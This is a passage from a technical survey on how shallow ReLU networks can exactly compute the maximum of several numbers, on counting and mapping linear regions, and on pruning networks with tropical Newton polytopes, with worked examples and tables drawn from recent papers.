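The positive terms add up to 59 and the negative ones to 45, which leaves 14, twice the highest score. This works because most of the terms cancel in pairs. Whenever x1 is the largest, P2 = R23, P3 = R13, P4 = R14 and Q = R24, so only P1 = 2x1 remains. The formula is symmetric enough that the same happens, with different pairs, when x2, x3 or x4 is the largest. If x5 is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x5, so subtracting the four negative terms from the five positive ones leaves 2x5.

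The formula takes pairwise maxima, but it does not eliminate candidates as a tournament does. Its second layer compares quantities such as 2x5 and x1 + x2, which are not the scores of any candidate. Such comparisons create creases, for example where 2x5 = x1 + x2, even though the order of the five numbers need not change there. The conditional proof had assumed that there were no such superfluous creases. The formula also uses the loophole in the integer case, because its coefficients are whole numbers until the final division by 2.

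Bakaev and colleagues found the formula by cutting up a polytope, a method that later proofs also use. If you cut a polytope into pieces, its support function is the sum of the support functions of the pieces, corrected for the faces they share. For example, cutting the segment from 0 to 2 at its midpoint gives

max(0, 2x) = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x) − x

where the last term belongs to the shared point 1. The maximum of four numbers corresponds to a tetrahedron, which splits into four identical pyramids with rhombus-shaped bases. Joining each pyramid to a fifth corner splits the simplex for five numbers into four pieces. These correspond to P1 to P4, while Q and the R terms correct for shared faces. The same principle gives a short proof of the Wang–Sun theorem, because any polytope can be cut into simplices and the support function of a simplex is a maximum.

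Applying the idea repeatedly reduces the number of hidden layers for n numbers to ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1. All the weights are binary fractions, so the bound that Averkov and colleagues proved applies, and this depth is within one layer of it.

### From six numbers to twelve

In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (July 2026), Rueß and colleagues used a computer search to find a representation of the maximum of twelve numbers. They combined blocks of the form max(A, B), where A and B are sums of pairwise maxima. Since the maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, they averaged each block over all orderings. They then only had to consider inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs the maximum is the last number, so all the creases in a combination of blocks must cancel and the remaining linear part must equal that number. Both conditions are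 linear equations in the blocks' coefficients, which a computer can solve in exact fractions.

They also showed how to reuse the solution in deeper networks. The table gives the largest number of inputs that each method can handle.

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

For ten to twelve numbers, decimal weights would need a third hidden layer, so the solution with two hidden layers has to use fractions such as thirds. Such a network only approximates the maximum when stored in floating point.

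In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently found formulas for five to eight numbers by a similar search. For eight numbers, they solved 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns. Their formulas differ from those of Rueß and colleagues, and they note that even their formula for five numbers is not unique.

These searches give little idea of why the formulas work. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a more transparent formula for six numbers. The numbers x0 to x5 are placed at the corners of a hexagon, with indices counted modulo 6, so x6 is x0. On each edge, μ(i) = max(x(i), x(i+1)) is the larger number, and δ(v) = max(x(v−1), x(v+1)) is the larger of the two neighbours of corner v. Then 12 times the maximum equals twice the sum of the six edge maxima, plus or minus the absolute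 values of 39 combinations. The last column of the table uses the numbers 9, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5, for which the edge maxima are 9, 6, 6, 3, 5 and 9.

| Combination | How many | Sign | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2μ(j) − 2μ(j+2) | 6 | + | 40 |
| μ(k+2) + μ(k+5) − μ(k+1) − μ(k+4) | 3 | + | 8 |
| μ(k+1) + μ(k+2) − μ(k+4) − μ(k+5) | 3 | − | 18 |
| μ(k+1) + μ(k+5) − μ(k+2) − μ(k+4) | 3 | − | 12 |
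| δ(v) − μ(v) − μ(v+1) + μ(v+3) | 6 | + | 26 |
| δ(v) − μ(v−1) − μ(v−2) + μ(v+2) | 6 | + | 30 |
| δ(v) − μ(v−1) − μ(v+1) + μ(v+3) | 6 | − | 18 |
| δ(v) − μ(v) − μ(v−2) + μ(v+2) | 6 | − | 24 |

Here j and v run from 0 to 5, and k from 0 to 2. The edge maxima add up to 38, so the total is 76 + 40 + 8 − 18 − 12 + 26 + 30 − 18 − 24 = 108, which is 12 × 9.

The proof rotates the hexagon so that the largest number is at corner 0, and then treats each corner together with its two neighbours. If the corner has the largest number of the three, that number is the maximum on both of its edges, and its four δ combinations cancel. In the example this happens at corner 2, which has 6 while its neighbours have 4 and 1. The other cases reduce to sums and differences that can be checked by hand.

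The resulting network has hidden layers of widths 17 and 41. The second layer has one unit for each of the 39 combinations and two that carry the remaining linear part. A tournament for six numbers has three hidden layers but only 17 ReLUs in total, compared with 58 here.

### Two hidden layers for every network

Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough, but thought that current techniques were unlikely to prove it. About three months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) gave two proofs in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, one using homological algebra and the other a direct construction. Both groups of authors relied heavily on AI models. For the direct proof, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out small cases, proposed the constructions, and later formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean.

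The direct proof builds the simplex, whose support function is the maximum, out of shapes that two hidden layers can produce. One hidden layer gives Minkowski sums of segments, such as parallelograms and their higher-dimensional versions, parallelepipeds. A second layer can add an apex to a parallelepiped to make a pyramid. The pyramid's support function is the larger of the support functions of its apex and its base, and the base's support function is a sum of pairwise maxima.

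Four numbers are enough to see the idea. If you glue a suitable pyramid with a parallelogram base to one face of the tetrahedron, you get a triangular prism. The prism is the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a segment, so its support function is just a maximum of three numbers plus a single ReLU. Solving for the tetrahedron gives

max(x1, x2, x3, x4) = max(x1, x2, x3) + ReLU(x4 − x1) + max(x2, x3, x4) − max(x4, max(x2, x3) + ReLU(x4 − x1))

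The first two terms on the right come from the prism, the third from the shared triangle and the last from the pyramid. For the scores 1, 4, 5 and 9, they give 5 + 8 + 9 − 13 = 9.

Everything on the right except the pyramid comes from triangles and segments, which have fewer dimensions than the tetrahedron. The general proof likewise expresses the simplex as a combination of pyramids, ignoring anything that comes from lower-dimensional shapes. The ignored terms are maxima of fewer numbers, and the same argument can be repeated on them until none are left.

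To find the right pyramids for n numbers, they enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, centre it on the origin and cut it wherever a coordinate is zero. For n = 3, this cuts a large triangle into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. For any n, exactly n of the pieces are copies of the original simplex. Each of the others is a Minkowski sum of lower-dimensional simplices, so it can be ignored.

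They then cover the enlarged simplex with n! · 2^(n−2) overlapping pyramids, half counted as positive and half as negative. At almost every point, the signed count is s!(n − 1 − s)!, where s is the number of positive coordinates, with a sign that alternates as s increases. The count is therefore constant on each piece, and the signed sum of the pyramids equals a weighted sum of the pieces. Only the n copies of the simplex matter in that sum, and each has weight (n − 1)!, up to a common sign. Their total weight is n!, up to that sign, so dividing by n! gives the maximum.

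Averkov and colleagues proved that a network with two hidden layers must divide by every prime up to about √n to compute the maximum of n numbers. Brunck and colleagues show that the weights need only polynomially many bits of precision.

The Wang–Sun theorem now implies that every ReLU network, however deep, has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. This includes the selection circuit built earlier from argmax units and gates, so the result also covers networks that output more than the value of the maximum. A ReLU network that carried out a hundred successive rounds of search would also have such an equivalent, although it might be extremely wide.

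### The cost in width

Zimmermann gives exact widths for a simplified version of this construction, the Caterpillar Net. The name comes from the tree-shaped patterns of comparisons behind its units. For four numbers, a typical second-layer unit is

ReLU(x4 − x1 + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − x4))

This unit compares x1 with x4 + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − x4). If x2, x3 and x4 are 6, 4 and 5, the second quantity is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7, which is higher than all three. As in the five-number formula, the unit compares a real score with a number that isn't any candidate's score, and other units have to correct for this.

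For n numbers the first layer has n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 units. The second has 3^(n−2)·C − n(n − 1) + 2, where C is the sum, for m from 2 to n − 1, of

(n choose m) · (m!/2) · (n − m) · m^(n−m−1)

With n = 4, C is 24 + 12 = 36, and the second layer has 9 × 36 − 12 + 2 = 314 units.

| Numbers compared | Tournament widths | Caterpillar Net widths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6, 3 | 11, 314 |
| 5 | 8, 5, 3 | 16, 9,702 |
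| 6 | 9, 5, 3 | 22, 315,872 |
| 10 | 15, 8, 5, 3 | 56, about 1.25 × 10^12 |

The two networks for four numbers have the same depth and compute the same function, but one has 9 ReLUs and the other has 325. Zimmermann does not write out the weights of the Caterpillar Net for large n, because the rule that defines them is computationally intractable.

These widths are upper bounds, and probably loose ones. For six numbers, the hexagon formula needs only 41 units in its second layer instead of 315,872. The width of the Caterpillar Net's second layer grows as 2^O(n log n), which improves on the 2^Θ(n²) that Zimmermann attributes to the original recursive construction.

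In the other direction, Safran proved that a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum exactly must have width at least about n²/8, whatever its weights. The maximum has a crease for each pair of inputs, where one overtakes the other as the largest. If the first layer is too narrow, a theorem about graphs implies that it misses all the creases between some three inputs. You can then hold the other inputs at values that let these three vary without switching any first-layer unit on or off. The first layer then acts as a linear map, so the second layer would have to compute the maximum of three numbers on its own, which one hidden layer can't do.

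The lower bound falls quickly with depth, growing as n^(4/3) for three hidden layers and n^(8/7) for four. For two hidden layers, there is still a large gap between the quadratic lower bound and the exponential upper bound. Most of this gap seems to concern the second layer, since the lower-bound argument is about the first, where the Caterpillar Net needs only about n²/2 units.

The gap largely disappears if the network may make small errors. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023), in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?*, showed that a network with two hidden layers of width n(n + 1) can make its average squared error as small as you like. Improving the accuracy requires larger weights but no more units. This may be the more relevant result for trained networks, since training only aims for a small error.

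### What this means for finding selection

A network can compute a maximum without being deep or containing a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The tournament, the nine-term formula, the formula from Wang and Basu, the hexagon network with one input repeated, and the Caterpillar Net all compute the maximum of five numbers. They give the same output for every input, so no input-output test can distinguish them.

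Ablation is also harder to interpret without a tournament bracket. In the nine-term formula, the last step in computing P1 is a ReLU that compares max(2x5, x1 + x2) with max(x1, x3) + max(x1, x4). For the scores 7, 4, 5, 2 and 3, switching it off reduces P1 from 14 to 11 and the output from 7 to 5.5, which is not any candidate's score. In a tournament, switching off a comparison unit removes one or more candidates, and the network still finds the maximum of the rest. A researcher who expected that behaviour would wrongly conclude that the ReLU plays no part in finding the maximum.

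But people and computers constructed all of these networks using algebra, and training may find different ones. The formulas depend on cancellation between many terms, and there is no obvious reason for gradient descent to arrive at such a delicate arrangement when a simpler one is available.

Restrictions on the network also rule out many of the strange solutions. With integer weights, computing the maximum of n numbers takes as many layers as a tournament. With floating-point weights, an exact solution still needs at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ layers. Juan Valerdi proved the original conjecture for input-convex networks, in which hidden units can't feed into later layers with negative weights, so one unit's output can't cancel another's. A network with 1,000 units per layer can't compute the exact maximum of 100 numbers in two hidden layers, because Safran's bound requires 1,224. None of these limits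 forces a network to use a bracket, but a detector designed for a network of known width and precision has to check far fewer possibilities than the general theorem allows.

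## Counting and mapping linear regions

The tournament and the Caterpillar Net for four numbers have different weights but compute the same function, so they have the same four linear regions. Looking at regions therefore removes the differences in weights that make these networks hard to compare. Since 2014, researchers have mostly counted regions to measure how complicated a function a network can compute. The count is nearly useless for finding selection. How the regions fit together is more informative, but nobody can map this completely for a network of ordinary size.

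### How many regions a network can have

Zhang and colleagues used Newton polytopes to derive an upper bound. If a network has d inputs and hidden layers of n1, n2, … units, its number of linear regions is at most the product, over all hidden layers l, of

C(n_l, 0) + C(n_l, 1) + … + C(n_l, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. They offered this as a demonstration of the tropical method, since Raghu and colleagues had already published the same bound in 2017.

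For one hidden layer, the bound counts the corners of a zonotope. Take the network

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(1 − x − y)

Each unit contributes a segment from the origin. With the offset as a third coordinate, the three segments end at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1). Their Minkowski sum is a slanted box with eight corners, one for each combination of active units. Only corners on the upper surface correspond to linear regions, and seven of the eight lie there. The exception is (0, 0, 0), the corner for no active units, which is directly below (0, 0, 1), the corner for all three. This matches the fact that at least one unit is always on, since x and y can't both be negative when x + y is greater than 1.

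In general, m units with d inputs give m segments in d + 1 dimensions. If the segments are in general position, a theorem of Gritzmann and Sturmfels implies that their zonotope has 2·[C(m−1, 0) + … + C(m−1, d)] corners. Dropping the offset coordinate projects it to a zonotope in d dimensions, its shadow, which has 2·[C(m−1, 0) + … + C(m−1, d−1)] corners. Because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, its upper and lower surfaces have equally many corners, and they share only the ones that project to corners of the shadow. The upper surface therefore has half the sum of the two counts, or C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d). In the example, the box has 8 corners and its shadow is a hexagon, so the upper surface has (8 + 6)/2 = 7 corners. Three lines in general position also cut a plane into 7 pieces.

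The same argument gives the product for deeper networks. Inside any region created by the earlier layers, each unit of the next layer receives an affine function of the input, so it switches on or off along a single hyperplane. The n_l units of that layer therefore cut the region into at most C(n_l, 0) + … + C(n_l, d) pieces.

The earlier two-layer example, max(−y, min(0, −x)), has two inputs and three units in each layer. Its bound is (1 + 3 + 3)² = 49, although it has only three linear regions and seven activation patterns.

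### Counts in trained networks

Some carefully constructed networks come close to the bound. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that training does not produce such networks. They trained networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task that should benefit from many regions. The bound for this architecture is 529³, or about 148 million. The networks started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 activation regions, roughly what a single layer of 96 units would give. The number rose during training, but only by a small factor. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference.

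Hanin and Rolnick explain that a network gets many regions only if its units switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. This requires very steep slopes or thresholds placed precisely within the range where a unit's input oscillates. Random initial weights are unlikely to provide either, and both seem hard to learn by gradient descent. They also proved an upper bound on the average number of activation regions per unit of volume. For N units and d inputs, with N at least d, the bound is (TN)^d/d!, where T depends on the gradients and biases but not directly on depth. T could in principle grow during training, so the evidence about trained networks comes from the experiments.

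The number of regions is small only when the network has few inputs. In networks trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the number of regions on planes through the origin and two training images again began near N²/2, where N is the number of hidden units, and changed little during training. A network with 60 hidden units has about 1,800 regions on such a plane, but the theorem allows up to 2^60, or about 10^18, in the full 784-dimensional space.

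In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) later compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. For each dataset, they counted both kinds of network's regions on the same bounded piece of a plane.

| Network | Training data | Parameters | Regions on the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 44,860 | 318 |
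| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 44,860 | 1,364 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 39,780 | 8,814 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 39,780 | 28,222 |

The convolutional networks have fewer parameters but more than twenty times as many regions, because each set of weights cuts the input space in many places. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem does not cover shared weights. Even for fully connected networks, the count depends on the data as well as the architecture, so you can't infer much about a network's procedure from the count alone.

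### Computing the regions exactly

SplineCam, the method that Humayun and colleagues used for these counts, computes every region on a two-dimensional slice without sampling. It starts from a polygon in the input space, often in the plane through three chosen images. Each first-layer unit switches along a straight line in that plane. SplineCam finds where these lines cross each other and the polygon's edges, joins the crossings into a graph and traces the smallest loops, each of which encloses one region. Within a region, the first layer computes a known affine function, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines there. SplineCam cuts each region along those lines and repeats this for each later layer. The output unit's line in each region gives the exact decision boundary.

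Humayun and colleagues' method took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions for a single layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs, and about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. To simplify the calculation, they replaced max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. This is sensible for studying the general shape of the partition, but it removes an explicit maximum from the network.

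*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves extending SplineCam efficiently to higher-dimensional slices to future work. The restriction to two dimensions seriously limits its use for studying selection. Suppose a network computes the maximum of ten scores and the slice varies only the first two, x1 and x2. The slice then contains at most three regions, one where x1 wins, one where x2 wins, and one where the largest of the eight fixed scores wins, so the other seven candidates never appear.

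*Tropical Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Lezeau, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives a symbolic method that covers the whole input space. It converts the network to a difference F − G and finds the polyhedron on which each term of F is the largest, then does the same for G. It then intersects every polyhedron of F with every one of G, discards the intersections that are empty or flat, and merges those that touch and have the same affine function.

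In the three-candidate network from earlier, F has ten terms that matter and G has four, so the method checks 40 intersections. Ten have full dimension, and these merge into the three regions of max(x1, x2, x3) − x3. Merging removes the extra pieces created by units that carry values forward, which the recurrence could not remove.

Most of the computation goes into the conversion and the intersections. The table shows averages over 25 random networks of each size, next to the product bound.

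| Inputs | Hidden layers | Upper bound | Average regions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 14.2 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 5 | 26 | 20.9 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 16 | 5.6 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 32 | 14.7 | 38.5 |

The calculation takes eight times as long for a network with two layers of three and two units as for one with a single layer of five, although the two-layer network has fewer regions. A simpler method evaluates the gradient at 1,000 random points and counts the distinct values. It takes about 0.2 seconds and gives similar average counts, but it can miss very small regions and any region outside the sampled box.

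The largest network that Lezeau and colleagues converted classifies MNIST digits with 85% accuracy, using 784 inputs, four hidden units and ten outputs. Its tropical form has 144 terms, and they found exactly nine linear regions. They describe one region as partly made up of several very small bounded polyhedra, which can't be right, because the four hidden units respond to only four directions in the input space and every region is therefore unbounded in the other 780. The small pieces may be a numerical artefact. Four hidden units are also probably too few to implement a search circuit.

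### Why counting is hard

Faster software will not remove the difficulty in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The hard cases include networks that do nothing but compare pairs of inputs:

f(x) = sum of ReLU(x_i − x_j) over some chosen pairs (i, j)

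Each region of this function corresponds to a consistent set of results for the chosen comparisons. Comparing all three pairs among three numbers gives eight conceivable sets of results. Two of them are impossible cycles, such as x1 > x2 > x3 > x1, so six regions remain, one for each ordering. Comparing all pairs among n numbers gives n! regions, but no efficient way to count the regions is known for an arbitrary choice of pairs.

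With one hidden layer, you can check efficiently whether there is more than one linear region by grouping the units that switch along the same hyperplane and testing whether their bends cancel. With two hidden layers, even this question is NP-complete. Stargalla and colleagues show how to turn any logical formula with n variables into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution. If the formula has a solution, the network has a bump of height 1/(n + 1) in a small box around it. Finding out whether the bump exists therefore tells you whether the formula has a solution.

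The same construction shows that it is hard to confirm that a network computes a maximum. Adding the bump network to a two-layer tournament for four of the inputs gives a network that equals the maximum of those four everywhere only if the formula has no solution. More generally, Stargalla and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete. With three or more hidden layers, even approximating the number of regions to within an exponential factor is NP-hard.

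These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier, but even the easiest cases can have too many regions to list. *On polytopes*, a blog post, gives the example of a layer that applies one ReLU to each coordinate of a d-dimensional input. The sign of each coordinate can vary independently, so the layer has 2^d regions, or about 10^236 for an MNIST image. That number is easy to compute, but no algorithm could list that many regions. The post therefore criticises a paper by Balestriero and LeCun for calling an enumeration method fast because its running time is linear in the number of regions.

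### The regions of a maximum

The maximum of n numbers has only n linear regions, one for each input that can be the largest. Lezeau and colleagues' formula for functions that are unchanged when their inputs are reordered gives the same count. If the inputs are sorted from largest to smallest, the maximum is the first one, so its gradient is (1, 0, …, 0). This vector has n!/(n − 1)! = n different rearrangements, and each is the gradient on one region.

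A network that computes the maximum usually has far more activation patterns than the function has linear regions. In the tournament for four numbers, 33 patterns occur on full-dimensional regions, while the function has four linear regions. The pattern depends on which number wins each match and on the signs of x1, x3 and the winner of the first match, because these signs determine which carrying units are active.

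Neither number is enough to identify selection. The function max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) also has four linear regions, but they come from two independent thresholds. ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), a function of one input with three bends, has four as well.

The walls between the regions distinguish these functions. In the maximum of four numbers, any two can tie for largest while the others are lower, so every pair of regions shares a wall and there are six walls. The two thresholds divide the plane into quadrants, which have four walls because opposite quadrants meet only at the origin. The regions of the function with three bends lie in a row, so there are three walls. For convex functions like these, the walls correspond to edges on the Newton polytope with offsets included. These edges form a tetrahedron for the maximum, a square for the two thresholds, and a chain of three along the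 top of a polygon for the function with three bends.

Like the Newton polytope, the walls don't show whether the quantities being compared are scores of alternatives. The gradients on either side of a wall are better evidence, at least if the network passes on something that belongs to the winner. In the selection circuit made of argmax units and gates, the output equals candidate 1's content when its score leads by at least 2^−p. The gradient there is 1 for that content and 0 for everything else, including the scores. When candidate 2 takes the lead, the gradient is 1 for its content instead. Independent thresholds don't produce this pattern, in which only the scores determine where the wall is but only the contents have nonzero gradients on either side.

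Because the circuit is continuous, this wall is a narrow strip. With two candidates and p = 16, the strip is where the two scores differ by less than about 0.000015. Random sampling would almost never land in it but would easily find the large regions on both sides, which is enough to see the gradient change without counting regions.

### Regions in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have mostly used regions for other purposes. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed them as basic units for describing what a network has learned. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, such as one in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers therefore often look for meaningful directions, which are combinations of neurons. But doubling all the activations in a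 layer can switch later neurons on or off without changing the activations' direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

Within one activation region, which Black and colleagues call a "polytope", the later layers act as a single affine map, so this problem does not arise. They label each region with a "spline code", the activation pattern of the layers under study. They predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each, and that region boundaries would be denser where the meaning changes. They report support for both predictions in image classifiers and language models, although language models often use smooth activation functions, for which regions are only approximate. They also concede that regions are much harder to reason about than directions.

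For the four-number tournament, you can read the winner from the spline code only if you know which bits record comparisons. Grouping codes that produce the same affine map recovers the four linear regions but loses the connection to particular units.

Humayun and colleagues studied how densely regions are packed by training two networks of the same size, one to reproduce a simple outline in an image and the other a convoluted one. The convoluted outline produced a much finer partition. In a similar three-dimensional task, many units in the deeper layers had boundaries close to the surface the network was learning. This makes selection harder to locate in the weights, because if many units bend the function near the same surface, no single unit performs the comparison.

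The density of regions also changes during training. *On polytopes* describes a later paper by Humayun and colleagues, *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, which reports that regions are dense around the training examples early on, then thin out there and concentrate near the boundaries between classes. The post compares this to small magnets glued to a soft trampoline above a large magnet. Each small magnet first makes its own dent or bump, but the sheet gradually settles into flat areas with steep edges.

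According to the post, a related group computed similar summary statistics of which units were on in a Llama language model, and trained a small separate model on them to recognise toxic inputs. The post suggests this may work because fine-tuning on human feedback resembles memorisation, and so may leave the function more sharply curved around inputs where it has changed the model's behaviour. This is a guess, and the post warns that it may misunderstand the experiment. Either way, the classifier uses overall statistics, a bit like temperature or pressure, and doesn't identify any mechanism that computes toxicity.

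### Are individual regions just noise?

*On polytopes* mainly argues that individual regions are mostly noise. If you draw sin(x) between 0 and π with straight lines that join randomly chosen points on the curve, the lengths of the lines depend on which points you chose, so you can learn almost nothing about the sine function from them. With many lines, you can learn something from averages, because a good approximation needs more bends where the curve turns sharply, so the density of bends roughly measures curvature. The post argues that every successful use of regions its author has seen, including the work on training and toxicity, really measures curvature. It is harsher about tropical geometry, comparing its use here to "trying to see DNA patterns in the arrangement of stars".

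A commenter under the post argued that splitting a ReLU network into two convex functions could be useful even though the split is not unique, because those functions are much easier to analyse than piecewise linear functions in general. The commenter added that only sustained work by an expert in the field could settle whether tropical geometry helps with real networks.

The reply is a reasonable defence of further research, but it does not answer the point about noise. Every accidental bend in the network's function must also appear in at least one of the two convex parts, and the standard recurrence adds more bends.

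However, the sine example assumes that the network is approximating a smooth function. The function max(x, y) has a corner wherever x = y, so a network that has learned to compute it must bend near there, wherever its other bends are. The bend is also larger. Between 0 and π, the slope of sin(x) falls from 1 to −1, so with 100 straight pieces it changes by only about 0.02 at each joint. At a tie between x and y, the gradient of the maximum changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), however many units the network has. A trained network might spread this change over several nearby bends, but they would still add up to the full jump.

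The post also allows for structure on a larger scale, such as neural collapse, a tendency of trained classifiers to line up with their output classes in a roughly piecewise linear way, with pieces much larger than individual regions. It also discusses *From Hard to Soft*, which replaces the single active piece of a convex function with a probability for each piece, using something like a softmax. For the maximum of n numbers, the pieces are the numbers themselves, so these probabilities are a soft argmax.

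The objection seems right about most regions in most networks, and it is a good reason not to catalogue them one by one. But measuring only curvature is not enough to find selection, because a high density of bends shows that the function turns sharply somewhere without showing which candidates are tied there. The useful features are probably the large changes in gradient. One way to separate them from noise would be to train the same architecture from several random starting points and keep only the boundaries that appear in the same place each time.

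## Pruning and compressing networks with Newton polytopes

If most of a network's linear regions are accidents of training, it may help to simplify the network before looking for selection in it. Engineers save memory and computation by pruning a trained network, which means deleting weights or whole units, or by merging units or replacing a layer with a smaller one. Since 2019 a few researchers, most of them working with Petros Maragos in Athens, have used Newton polytopes to decide what to remove. Their methods run on networks with millions of parameters, far larger than any that anyone has expanded in max-plus form. But they are designed to find units that the network can do without, and these may include units that compare two candidates.

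### Nearby polytopes, nearby functions

The common idea is that two tropical polynomials with nearly the same Newton polytope, offsets included, are nearly the same function. Misiakos, Smyrnis and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Approximation Based on Hausdorff Distance of Tropical Zonotopes*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, and Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2026), in *TropNNC*, sharpened it. They use the Hausdorff distance H, which is the farthest that any point of either polytope lies from the other polytope. If p and p̃ have polytopes P and P̃, then for every input x of length at most r,

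|p(x) − p̃(x)| ≤ √(r² + 1) · H(P, P̃)

p(x) is the largest inner product of (x, 1) with a point of P. Some point of P̃ lies within H of the point that attains this maximum, and (x, 1) has length at most √(r² + 1), so moving from one point to the other changes the inner product by no more than the bound.

Take two hidden units whose weights point in nearly the same direction:

f(x, y) = ReLU(3x + 0.4y) + ReLU(3x − 0.4y)

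The two units contribute segments from the origin to (3, 0.4) and (3, −0.4), so the zonotope is a thin rhombus with its far corner at (6, 0). Adding the two vectors gives a single unit, ReLU(6x), whose polytope is the long diagonal of the rhombus. The other two corners lie 0.4 away from this diagonal, so H = 0.4. For inputs of length at most 1, the error bound is √2 × 0.4, or about 0.57. The actual error is largest at (0, 1), where the original network outputs 0.4 and the merged one outputs 0.

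Misiakos and colleagues had replaced similar units with their average instead of their sum. Here that gives ReLU(3x), which outputs 3 at (1, 0) instead of 6. They measured distances only between corners. By that measure the average looks slightly better than the sum (3.00 against 3.03), because the corners at (3, ±0.4) are far from both ends of the diagonal. When distances can be measured to any point of the polytope, the sum is clearly better.

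The bound grows with r, and the error itself can grow without limit. Fotopoulos and colleagues give the example

ReLU(5 − x) + ReLU(5 + x) + ReLU(x)

With offsets included, the three segments end at (−1, 5), (1, 5) and (1, 0). The first two are closest, and merging them gives (0, 10), which is the constant 10. The merged network is exact for x between −5 and 5, but at x = 20 it outputs 30 instead of 45. If we ignore the offsets when deciding which units are similar, the second and third merge instead. That network is exact when x is large, whether positive or negative, and off by at most 2.5 in between.

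The bad merge would be especially harmful in a selection circuit. If x were the difference between two scores, the first two units would switch off when one score led the other by more than 5, and the merge would remove both tests.

### Pruning that keeps the decision boundary

Alfarra and colleagues try to preserve only a classifier's decision boundary, whose polytope is the convex hull of two zonotopes. You can delete a unit without moving the boundary if it affects only corners inside this hull.

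Alfarra and colleagues first used this polytope to study the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that would train just as well on its own if it started from the same initial weights. They trained a network with two inputs, 40 hidden units and two outputs, removed the smallest weights, and retrained what was left from four different starting points. The polytope's orientation changed much less when the pruned network started from its original initial weights than when it started from any of the other three points, which were random. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the evidence consists mostly of plots of one very small network.

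Their pruning method minimises

½(‖G̃1 − G1‖² + ‖G̃2 − G2‖²) + λ1·L(G̃1) + λ2·L(G̃2)

The rows of G1 and G2 are the segments of the two zonotopes, the tildes mark the pruned network, and L adds up the lengths of the rows. The first part keeps each segment close to its original, and the second shrinks short segments to zero. A segment is short when the unit's input weights, multiplied by its output weights, are small. In practice this is close to ordinary magnitude pruning, except that it uses both sets of weights. It compares segments one at a time, so it does not directly identify units hidden inside the hull, although those were the motivation.

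The theory covers only one hidden layer, so for deeper networks Alfarra and colleagues apply the method to one pair of layers at a time, starting from the input. They tested it on AlexNet and VGG16, two image classifiers that they adapted to small images, and pruned only the fully connected layers at the end. The datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes). They could remove about 90% of the parameters in those layers with little loss of accuracy. On AlexNet, the method was 2 to 3 percentage points better than three rules that delete the smallest weights, measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against pruning. On VGG16 it roughly matched them, except on CIFAR-100, where it was slightly worse. Alfarra and colleagues say they aimed for a new perspective, not a better pruning method, which seems fair given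 these results.

### Dividing tropical polynomials

The Athens group began with *Tropical Polynomial Division and Neural Networks* (2019), in which Georgios Smyrnis and Maragos gave an algorithm for approximately dividing one tropical polynomial by another. They used it to shrink multiclass classifiers in *Multiclass Neural Network Minimization via Tropical Newton Polytope Approximation* (2020). Kordonis and Maragos extended the theory from integer to real coefficients in *Revisiting Tropical Polynomial Division* (2025).

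Ordinary division writes p as qd + r. In max-plus algebra this becomes p = max(q + d, r). The quotient q is the largest tropical polynomial for which q + d never exceeds p, and the remainder r is the smallest one that makes up the difference. Kordonis and Maragos divide

p(x) = max(−2x − 1, 1, x + 1, 3x − 3) by d(x) = max(x, 2x − 1)

The difference p − d is not convex, since it is flat between 0 and 1 and falls between 1 and 2. The quotient is the largest convex function below it:

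q(x) = max(−3x − 1, 1 − x, 1 − x/2, x − 2)

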